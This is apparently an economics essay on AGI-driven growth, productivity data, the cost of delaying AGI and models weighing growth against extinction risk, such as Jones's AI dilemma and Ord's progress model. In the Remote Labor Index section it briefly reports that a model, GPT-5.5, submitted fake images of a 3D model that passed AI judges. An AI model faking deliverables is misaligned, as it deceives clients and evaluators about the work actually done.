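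Potlogea and Ho think GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. They also ran the model assuming that displaced workers can't move to other tasks, investors are unsure how much AI will ever be able to do, and AI developers capture only part of the value they create. Under these assumptions, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and aren't Epoch's own forecasts. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

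| Forecast | Method | Result | Can AI speed up research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Savings per task | 0.07 points a year | No |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same formula, other inputs | 0.68 points a year | No |
| OECD | Savings per task, by industry | 0.2 to 1.3 points a year | No |
| Karger and colleagues | Survey | Growth of 2.5 percent, or 3.5 if AI progress is rapid | Left to each forecaster |
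| Wachter and Wachter | Company investment | 0.8, 2.8 or 8.3 points a year to 2030 | Only as unexplained jumps in productivity |
| GATE | Simulation of ideal investment | Growth of 23 percent in 2027 | Yes, but only research on chips and AI |

### What the statistics show so far

By late 2026, AI had affected the US economy mostly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, compares the actual economy with a simulated one that had no data-centre boom. He finds that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, although companies now spend about 840 billion dollars a year on data centres and the computers in them. Much of that spending is not new, since companies were already building data centres before 2024. The increase over the earlier trend is 1.3 percent of GDP, and about three quarters of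 it goes on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The total effect is about 0.6 percent if the estimate includes extra spending by shareholders, whose shares rose in value during the boom.

This is extra demand, but the growth case is about productivity, and Furman writes that the signs of an effect there are "debatable and not large". In July he estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026), *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

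In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that productivity growth has picked up, but probably for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of productivity that excludes gains from working people and machines harder. It rose by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent.

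Yet the AI industry's own output has grown very quickly. Korinek and McKelvey estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) that US spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, to 219 billion dollars. The price of AI output of a given quality fell by 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much. Multiplying the two gives a 39-fold rise in the output that customers use. Progress in training new models was slower, and the growth rate for customer use and training combined was a little over 2,000 percent.

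Hardly any of this appears in GDP. Falling prices cancel most of the rise in quantity, so the industry contributed only about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Statisticians also adjust much less for improving quality than Korinek and McKelvey do. Most AI output goes into other products, and GDP includes it only through the prices of the final products people buy. If all the improvement in quality had passed into those products, real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey offer these figures as upper bounds. They measure quality by benchmark scores, and a model that scores much better on a test may be only slightly more useful to an accountant.

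They doubt that this gap will last if AI becomes a substitute for workers. The price of AI would then depend on what it costs to hire a person rather than on what last year's AI cost, so it might fall more slowly. Growth in AI output would then show up much more directly in GDP.

### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures this kind of substitution more directly than most benchmarks. According to Xinzhiyuan's *AI Workers Ranked* (2026), the index consists of 240 real freelance projects from Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. AI agents receive the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare the result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

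When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for the newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

The success rate also affects the cost of each acceptable result. The projects were worth about 600 dollars each on average, and the July test allowed Fable 5 up to 150 dollars per attempt. At a success rate of 16.1 percent, each acceptable result would cost up to 930 dollars, more than the freelancer charged. At 41.3 percent and the same budget, it would cost up to about 360 dollars. A person still has to check which results are acceptable. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, the judges overstated the success rate of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images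 of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a written brief and a clear end. Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics, where the models had to find the background themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the best models an average score of 65 percent in October. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

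AI's ability to do paid work is rising very fast, while its measured effect on productivity is still small. Both the optimists and the skeptics can explain this gap by weak links and slow adoption. But the data count against the fastest forecasts, such as GATE's 23 percent growth in 2027, which would have to begin within weeks.

### Working out the bet

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AGI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year for ten years, and otherwise growth stays at 2 percent. If the bet succeeds, output after ten years is

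1.10^10 / 1.02^10 = 2.13

times what it would have been. Expected output is therefore higher by 0.10 × 1.13, or about 11 percent. (If growth compounds continuously and not once a year, the figures are 2.2 times and 12 percent.) A certain rise in growth from 2 to 3.1 percent would have the same effect on expected output. In other words, a one-in-ten chance of AGI-driven growth is worth nearly as much output as the OECD's most optimistic scenario would bring for sure.

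Estimates of the probability fall on both sides of 10 percent. If the rapid scenario happens, the surveyed economists' range leaves roughly a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Multiplying that by the scenario's 14 percent chance gives about 1.4 percent, although this leaves out the possibility that AI becomes this capable after 2030. Erdil and Besiroglu give much higher odds, an even chance of explosive growth this century. Even at 1.4 percent, the bet adds about 1.6 percent to expected output, or several hundred billion dollars a year for the United States.

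Expected output overstates the value of low-odds bets because extra income matters less to people as they get richer. The table compares the original bet with a 1 percent chance of 30 percent growth for ten years. The last two columns give the guaranteed rise in income that people would value as much as each bet, assuming everyone shared the gains equally.

| Bet | Rise in expected output | Certain equivalent, γ = 1 | Certain equivalent, γ = 2 |
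|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of 10 percent growth | 11 percent | 7.8 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 1 percent chance of 30 percent growth | 10 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.9 percent |

The two bets add almost the same expected output, but the long shot is worth a third as much as the other bet at γ = 1 and a sixth as much at γ = 2. Expected output therefore overstates the case for acceleration when a supporter relies on explosive growth at very low odds. It overstates the case much less for a supporter who thinks moderately fast growth is fairly likely.

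### How much GATE would invest

GATE implies a much larger bet. Potlogea and Ho report that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, almost a quarter of world output and about 65 times what the five big American companies invested that year. They reason that the world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce much of that value every year, so getting it even slightly sooner could justify an enormous expense.

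The result assumes an ideal planner who invests for the whole world to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption. By default, the planner also knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take. The optimal investment barely changes when Potlogea and Ho assume that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. It falls to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending, when they also assume a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.

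They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit that they can't fully explain it. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will get cheap, or know something that the model leaves out. Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, from investment to growth, and find that what companies actually spend implies a gain of about 5 percent of GDP. Someone who trusts investors more than models could take GATE's 25 trillion as a sign that its growth forecasts are too high.

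The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, also calls some of its assumptions about costs controversial, but values the model as "a starting point to argue about". The model's most important omission for the case for acceleration is harm from AI. GATE's planner maximises consumption in a world where AI can't cause a catastrophe, so the model can't show that 25 trillion dollars, or any other amount, would be worth the danger. Potlogea and Ho say the harms need to be weighed separately.

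### Buying shares and making policy

People who fear AI often make the same financial bets as people who want more of it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay out if the whole stock market rises sharply. They believe AI will transform the economy and might kill everyone, but only the first belief matters much to an investor. Their investment views conflict with those of people who think "it's all a bubble".

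A rising price for AI shares is poor evidence that AI is safe. Nvidia shares and savings accounts would be equally worthless after human extinction, so an investor choosing between them can ignore that outcome, but a government deciding how fast AI should arrive can't. Someone might even buy AI shares as insurance against a future they would vote to postpone. For example, an accountant who expects AI to take over accounting could buy them so that any gains would help make up for a lost salary.

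Most proposed policies also involve smaller stakes than the 11 percent above, which compares a 10 percent chance of fast growth with no chance at all. Hardly anyone proposes giving up AGI forever. A policy that raised the chance from 10 to 11 percent would add only about 1.1 percent to expected output. A policy that left the chance unchanged but brought AGI forward by a year would add even less. If fast growth does happen, a year's delay reduces output by about 7 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is 0.7 percent, and at the 1.4 percent chance implied by the survey, it is about 0.1 percent. Lower odds therefore reduce the expected loss from delay. They may also reduce the danger, if only very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe.

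The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the economists in its survey about a deliberate attempt at acceleration, a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which the federal government would spend about 120 billion dollars a year on AI research and infrastructure, funded by a 0.7 percent sales tax. They expected it to raise annual growth by 0.2 percentage points by 2030. In a 32-trillion-dollar economy, one year of that extra growth would add 64 billion dollars to output in every later year, so two years of it would add more than the programme's annual cost. But the economists expected the same increase in growth from retraining people who lose their jobs to automation, which would not bring AGI any closer.

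## What a year of delay costs in lost output

Clancy values one year of slightly faster progress at 1.2 trillion dollars, because every later year builds on the higher level. Supporters of acceleration use the same reasoning to estimate the cost of delaying AGI. Their estimates vary enormously with the discount rate and also depend on how much growth existing AI would provide during the delay.

### From a trillion dollars to an AI pause

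In Clancy's example, each American gains only 0.1 percent more income and 1.8 more days of life, but across 340 million people the extra days alone add up to more than a million years. This simple estimate ignores population growth and treats a dollar in 25 years as worth a dollar now, so Clancy also built a calculator that corrects for both. As Clancy explains in *What is progress worth?*, it finds the yearly cash payments that would benefit people as much as the extra progress, then works out how much money would have to be invested today, at market interest rates, to fund them. The calculator follows the economy for 300 years, according to Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026). With its default settings, the answer is again about 1.2 trillion dollars.

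Krier (2026) applied the essay to AI in a post that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in June. He writes that talk of pausing AI development makes him think of the value that would be lost over the years, the people who would stay in absolute poverty for longer, and the deaths from delayed medical advances. He allows that some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thinks the "evidentiary bar" for delaying a technology should be high.

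Clancy's essay is about policies such as spending more on research, releasing data from clinical trials and building homes in innovative cities, not about AI. None of these policies is likely to cause a catastrophe, so Clancy's calculation can leave out that risk. An AI pause is a response to danger, which Krier's comparison doesn't count.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) weighs the historical benefits of science against the chance that faster biology helps terrorists engineer deadly viruses. If these viruses can't end civilisation, faster science is worth it as long as they kill fewer than about 15 people in 10,000 each year, and the forecasts Clancy trusts most are well below that. If they could cause extinction, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes. Subject experts gave odds of extinction about 140 times as high as those given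 by people with a record of accurate forecasting. On the experts' figures, in one version of the model, speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the lower forecasts and still favours faster science. Meeting Krier's high bar requires this kind of comparison, not just a trillion-dollar estimate of the benefits.

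### The loss if AGI arrives a year late

If AGI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but arrives a year late, output grows by a factor of 1.02 in the first year instead of 1.10. The late economy is then

1.02 / 1.10 = 0.927

times the size of the other one, or 7.3 percent smaller, for as long as both are growing fast. (With continuous compounding, the gap is 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7 percent.)

The loss stays the same as a percentage of output, but it grows in dollars as the economy grows. For the United States, which produces about $32 trillion a year, the loss would be about $2.6 trillion in the first year and $6 trillion in the tenth. In the thirtieth year it would be about $41 trillion, more than the economy produces today.

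Adding up these losses requires a discount rate, r, which sets how much less a dollar counts for each year it lies in the future. The present value of the loss in year n, as a share of today's annual output, is

0.08 × 1.10^(n−1) / (1 + r)^n

The table adds these up for periods of fast growth lasting 10 and 30 years. The totals are in years of present output, so 1.0 means that the delay costs as much as the country now produces in a year.

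| Discount rate | Fast growth lasts 10 years | Fast growth lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| 3 percent | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 7 percent | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 percent | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 15 percent | 0.6 | 1.2 |

For the United States, this ranges from about 18 trillion to 420 trillion dollars. If the discount rate is below 10 percent, each year's loss has a higher present value than the one before, because the economy grows faster than the discount rate. The total then depends mostly on how long the fast growth lasts, which nobody knows, and has no limit if the growth never ends. If the discount rate is above 10 percent, each year's loss has a lower present value than the one before, and the total stays below a fixed limit, which is 1.6 years of output at a 15 percent rate.

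The higher discount rates are probably more appropriate here. People usually discount future money partly because they expect to be richer and need it less, and in this example they get richer by 10 percent a year. If doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them (γ = 1), that reason alone justifies a rate of about 10 percent. A 3 percent rate makes sense in a slow-growing economy, but applying it to 30 years of AGI-driven growth makes the total about three times too high. Even so, two years of output is an enormous loss. If the chance of such growth is only one in ten, the expected loss is still about a fifth of a year's output, or 7 trillion dollars.

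The table also assumes that fast growth lasts a set number of years, whenever it starts. The late economy therefore has its last fast year after the other one has slowed down, and it catches up completely. The delay would cost a lot of output in the meantime, but people a century later would be no poorer. If fast growth instead stopped on a fixed date, the late economy would get one fewer fast year and stay 7.3 percent smaller permanently.

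### Skipping the first song

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord asks a similar question about how humanity's whole future will end. He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything one year ahead of schedule, including science, wealth, institutions and morals. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality of life, which could be far better. But if humanity ends because of something it invents, the burst also brings the end forward by a year, and nothing makes up for the skipped year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

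Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, works this out formally. Let N be the value of a year of human civilisation now and E the value of its final year. Bringing progress forward by one year changes the total value of the future by about

E − N, if the end date is fixed

−N, if the end also comes a year earlier

There are also cases in between. Suppose that each year of faster progress brings the end forward by a fraction f of a year. The change is then (1 − f) × E − N, which is positive only if

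f < 1 − N/E

If civilisation's final year is ten times as good as the present one, speeding up is worthwhile unless each year gained brings the end forward by more than 0.9 years. For someone unsure whether the end date is fixed or moves forward with progress, speeding up stops being worthwhile when the probability of a fixed date falls below the ratio of the present year's value to the final year's, or 10 percent in this example. Ord thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but it requires believing that civilisation's last years will be much better than the present, and a record of rising living standards doesn't establish that.

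A delay has the opposite effect. If the end date is fixed, a year's delay loses E − N, and if the end moves with progress, it adds a year at today's quality of life. Neither result depends on how long humanity's future is, because a one-year delay removes or adds only about a year's worth of value. But if AGI would permanently raise the pace of progress and the end date is fixed, the loss from never building it would grow with the length of the future. Ord suspects that most inventions of this kind would happen eventually anyway, in which case making one now only brings it forward.

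*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies that futures with a fixed end are likely to contain much more value than futures in which humanity destroys itself, because a civilisation that survives its own inventions has probably spread widely, governed itself well and lasted a long time. If both kinds of future are equally likely, it argues, people should act as if theirs has a fixed end, and speed up. It concedes that this argument fails if self-destruction is much more likely, and that speeding up may make self-destruction more likely. The reply also has a problem on Ord's own terms, because how long a civilisation lasts doesn't affect the value of reaching each stage a year sooner. The reply can therefore count only the higher quality of the final years, which Ord's formula already includes.

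A supporter of acceleration could also say that the end is too far away to matter. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a dollar in 300 years is worth about a hundredth of a cent today. Clancy's calculator follows both of its paths for the same 300 years, which in effect assumes a fixed end. Ord accepts discounting for money but not for wellbeing. He writes that with such discounting, progress would be good only because people today ignore a loss to people later, which he likens to robbing tomorrow to pay for today. Discounting is an even weaker defence for AI, because the catastrophe that Amodei and others fear could come within a few years. At 3 percent, a loss ten years from now counts for about three quarters of its value.

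Hardly anyone is certain that AGI would destroy humanity soon after it arrived, but if that were certain, a year's delay would give everyone an extra year of life and cause none of the losses in the table. Ord says that supporters of progress need to state how they think humanity will end, but that he isn't arguing against progress itself. His model also moves everything forward together, whereas an AI pause would hold back one technology while medicine, safety research and government carried on. A pause could therefore be better than the model implies if people used the time to prepare, or worse if AGI would protect humanity from other dangers.

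### What a pause would stop

Barnett argues that pausing AI would eventually mean pausing nearly all progress. If AI that replaces human labour raises growth tenfold, as simple models predict, it will eventually account for almost all new technology and almost every rise in living standards. This is his reply to supporters of a pause, who often say that they favour technology and growth in every area except AI. He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many. Most of the others later came to depend on it.

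One reader replied that even if AI stopped getting more intelligent at its 2027 level, growth would still rise to well above 5 percent a year, mostly because companies would keep adapting AI to robots. In the reader's view, current models already have enough general intelligence to replace a fair amount of manual labour, and the remaining work is ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce, training them for particular jobs and making chips use less energy. The reader expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030, even if a pause began by 2027.

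Barnett was confident that this wouldn't happen, with or without a pause. He also pointed out that "pause" can mean several things. The best-known proposals would limit the supply of advanced chips to AI companies, and robots need those chips too. Robotics lacks training data more than it lacks computing power, but one of the main ways to get that data is to simulate a robot's movements, which takes a lot of computing. So he thinks a limit on chips would slow robotics, though less than it would slow language models.

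This part of the disagreement is about the kind of pause. A ban on training larger models would leave companies free to run existing ones on as many chips as they could buy. A limit on chips would restrict that too, and so limit how far AI workers could spread through the economy. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) describes the milder kind of pause more precisely. The best current models would be freely available, and people could still adjust them with a small fraction of the computing power used to train them, build better software around them and reorganise companies to use them. Guthmann asks how much growth the world would lose under these rules, and had seen no great analysis of this.

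History suggests that a pause would leave plenty of work to do in adopting existing AI. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. This weakens Barnett's comparison, because a pause in 1880 would have come before the first commercial power station, while AI models are already in wide use. A closer parallel would be a freeze on generator design in 1900, which would have left factories free to keep replacing their steam engines for another twenty years.

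Businesses are still at an early stage with AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, as Tabarrok reports in *AI and Employment* (2026). The share was about 10 percent by late 2025, and it jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business. By October 2026, it was 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September.

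However, a firm can count as using AI while using it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

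*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines figures like these into an estimate for the US economy in mid-2026. People use AI noticeably in about 14 percent of work tasks, but only about one in every ten times they do those tasks, so AI plays a part in about 1.4 percent of all work. A middling assumption is that people get about 40 percent more done when they use AI.

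These numbers give a rough answer to Guthmann's question. If AI never reached any new tasks, but people came to use it every time they did the tasks in the 14 percent, productivity would rise by about 5 percent in total, or half a percentage point a year over ten years. The 14 percent leaves out tasks that AI could already help with but hardly anyone uses it for. If people used existing models in half of all tasks, which is near the high end of what researchers have rated as feasible, productivity would rise by about 19 percent, or 1.7 points a year.

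Anthropic reached a similar figure in 2025 with a different method. It had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The average time saving was about 80 percent. If everyone in the United States adopted such models over ten years and the models never improved, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. This estimate leaves out the time people spend checking the work and assumes that Claude succeeds at what people ask of it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cut the estimate by about half once it had data on failures.

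Growth would continue during a pause, as the critics say. An extra 0.5 to 1.8 points a year would be a large improvement on 2 percent, but it is between a sixteenth and a quarter of the 8 points that AGI adds in the example above. If existing AI raised growth to 3 percent during the year of waiting, the delay would leave the economy 6.4 percent smaller instead of 7.3 percent. If growth reached 5 percent, as Barnett's critic expects, the gap would be 4.5 percent.

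Korinek and colleagues find a similar contrast between their modest and extreme scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI reaches only a few more tasks while its use on them doubles, which is fairly close to a pause. US output is then 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and output is 32 percent higher. A pause that moved the world from the extreme path to the modest one would lower US output in 2030 by about 23 percent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and their model leaves out catastrophes and rapid progress in robotics.

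All these estimates may be too low for a pause that begins in 2027. Anthropic's conversations and the 14 percent figure both date from 2025, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. A later pause would sacrifice less growth while it lasts, because the models that keep spreading during it would be more capable.

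## How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Comparing the output lost to a delay with the lives lost in a catastrophe requires a common unit. Charles Jones uses wellbeing in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024. He asks how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for growth of 10 percent a year. The acceptable risk ranges from about 2 percent to 35 percent, depending on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk is more than 25 percent in every case he considers.

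### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year the AI runs, everyone's consumption grows at a rate g, and the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. Once society switches the AI off, growth stops and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

The decision depends on what a year of life is worth, as a multiple of a year's consumption:

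v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

Suppose g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent. The benefit is 10 percent more consumption in every later year. The expected loss is equivalent to 6 percent of consumption, because there is a 1 percent chance of losing years of life that are each worth six times a year's consumption (v = 6). Society should therefore carry on. But v rises as people get richer, because their lives get better while each extra dollar adds less. Society should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

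How soon that happens depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so v reaches 10 only when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
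|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

If the hazard δ is 2 percent instead, the first year costs 12 percent of consumption and the benefit is still 10 percent, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ. With log utility, society should use the AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1 percent, about 7 years if it is 1.5 percent, and not at all if it is above 1.67 percent. Jones writes that his two hazard figures are "completely made up", so the 40 years can't serve as a recommendation. But the model does show that even someone with log utility, who cares most about further growth, might have to refuse to use the AI if the hazard is slightly higher than they thought.

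The model also exaggerates the benefit of AI because it assumes no growth without it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* instead has the economy grow by 2 percent a year after the AI is switched off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years of use. Near log utility, the optimal period of use falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, a planner who would have used the AI no longer switches it on.

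### A single gamble

Jones's second model avoids the invented hazard rate. Society either adopts the AI for good or never does. Adoption brings a one-time risk of extinction, and if everyone survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2. In a talk called *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones named this choice the "Oppenheimer Question". The largest risk worth taking is

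δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the total wellbeing of everyone over time, with later wellbeing discounted. Readers can compare δ* with their own estimate of the danger. Jones also works out the answer for an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, and for one that halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

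| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29.0 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent | 26.9 percent |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent, because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With Jones's numbers, a year of life today provides 6 units of wellbeing, and a year of infinite consumption provides 7. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year closes half of that gap after discounting. AI can add only the other half, which justifies a risk of 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year already provides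 about two thirds of that second half, so even faster growth hardly changes the answer.

Log utility puts no ceiling on wellbeing, so infinite consumption means infinite wellbeing, and any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. A planner would accept a 99 percent risk of extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer values of γ above 1.

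### Longer lives and patient planners

Once γ is 2 or higher, halving the death rate matters far more than faster growth. Extra consumption adds little as utility nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience and another 1 percent for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate to 0.5 percent lowers the total discount from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of good years worth a third more. This alone justifies an extinction risk of about 25 percent. At γ = 2, also raising growth to 10 percent increases the acceptable risk only to 29 percent.

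So for anyone with γ of 2 or more, the economic case for a dangerous AI rests mostly on its medical benefits. The 29 percent figure also depends on Jones's assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would lower it to 0.75 percent, the largest acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls to about 18 percent.

Jones also finds that planners who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives. At γ = 2, lowering the total discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent cuts the extinction risk they would accept for infinite consumption from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, and removing discounting cuts it to zero. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on utility, so AI would only get them there sooner, while extinction would take away everything that comes after.

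If AI halves the death rate, patience has the opposite effect and raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent. The discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. At the lower rate, an endless stream of good years is worth 11 times as much, so a one-in-eleven chance of survival is enough to break even. Much of that extra value comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

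He also gives an example without this feature, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. If AI doubles that time, a planner who doesn't discount accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This follows from valuing all years of life equally, whether they extend an existing life or belong to someone who would never be born if humanity died out.

### A one-year delay in terms of wellbeing

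These cutoffs compare AI with no AI, not with AI that arrives later. Jones doesn't calculate how much a delay would reduce welfare, but we can do so using his utility functions.

Delaying 10 percent growth by a year lowers consumption by 7 or 8 percent for as long as the fast growth lasts, so the loss in dollars keeps rising. With log utility, the loss of wellbeing is the same every year, because losing a given percentage of consumption hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. At γ = 2, the loss of wellbeing shrinks as people get richer. The table converts this loss of wellbeing into days of life at today's standard of living.

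| γ | Loss per person after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years | Extra risk that one year's earlier arrival could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 days a year | 4.9 days a year | 4.9 days a year | 0.72 points |
| 2 | 4.6 days a year | 1.9 days a year | 6 hours a year | 0.19 points |
| 3 | 4.3 days a year | 0.7 days a year | under an hour a year | 0.11 points |

The last column shows the sum of the losses divided by the value of the whole future, using a total discount rate of 2 percent and assuming that fast growth continues indefinitely. This gives a number for the test in step 4 of the argument, B > Δp × L. At γ = 2, bringing AGI forward by a year is worth it only if doing so adds less than about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. For example, if the risk is 5 percent and another year of safety work would lower it to 4.8 percent, the delay is worthwhile.

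Medical progress also changes this result. If AGI would halve the death rate, a year's delay raises each person's chance of dying by half a percentage point, and at γ = 2 the break-even figure rises from 0.19 to 0.64 points. That is still small compared with most estimates of the total danger, but large for someone who doubts that an extra year would achieve much.

In Houlden's model, a six-month pause that makes the AI 5 or 10 percent less dangerous changes the value of the future by between −0.4 and +3.3 percent, with a small loss in most of the examples. Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the AI's yearly hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In the original results, planners with a high γ did best with no pause. In August 2025 Houlden announced that an error had made the code stop at a local optimum, and that after the correction a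 pause is best in two more cases. Houlden also warns that waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research, which is an assumption of the model.

### Comparing the gain with the right danger

The 4.9 percent cutoff is useful only when compared with an estimate of the actual risk, and those estimates vary widely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) collect estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. People with a record of accurate forecasting put the risk at 0.38 percent. At γ = 2 and with no medical benefits, the gamble is clearly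 worth taking at the forecasters' figure but not at the researchers' medians.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that the survey is a sound basis for policy. In a 2025 *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he lists ways such surveys go wrong, including framing and the tendency to overrate vivid dangers. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI researchers' association AAAI, who complained that many of the questions start from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. But Lashkari also notes that when nobody knows the probability of extinction, a planner might judge each choice by the worst plausible probability. A planner who thought anything from 0.38 to 10 percent was plausible would then turn the gamble down.

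People have to compare any estimate of extinction risk with the growth they expect from the same kind of AI. Jones points out that AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same scenarios where it raises living standards the most. Both outcomes depend on AI that can outdo human scientists.

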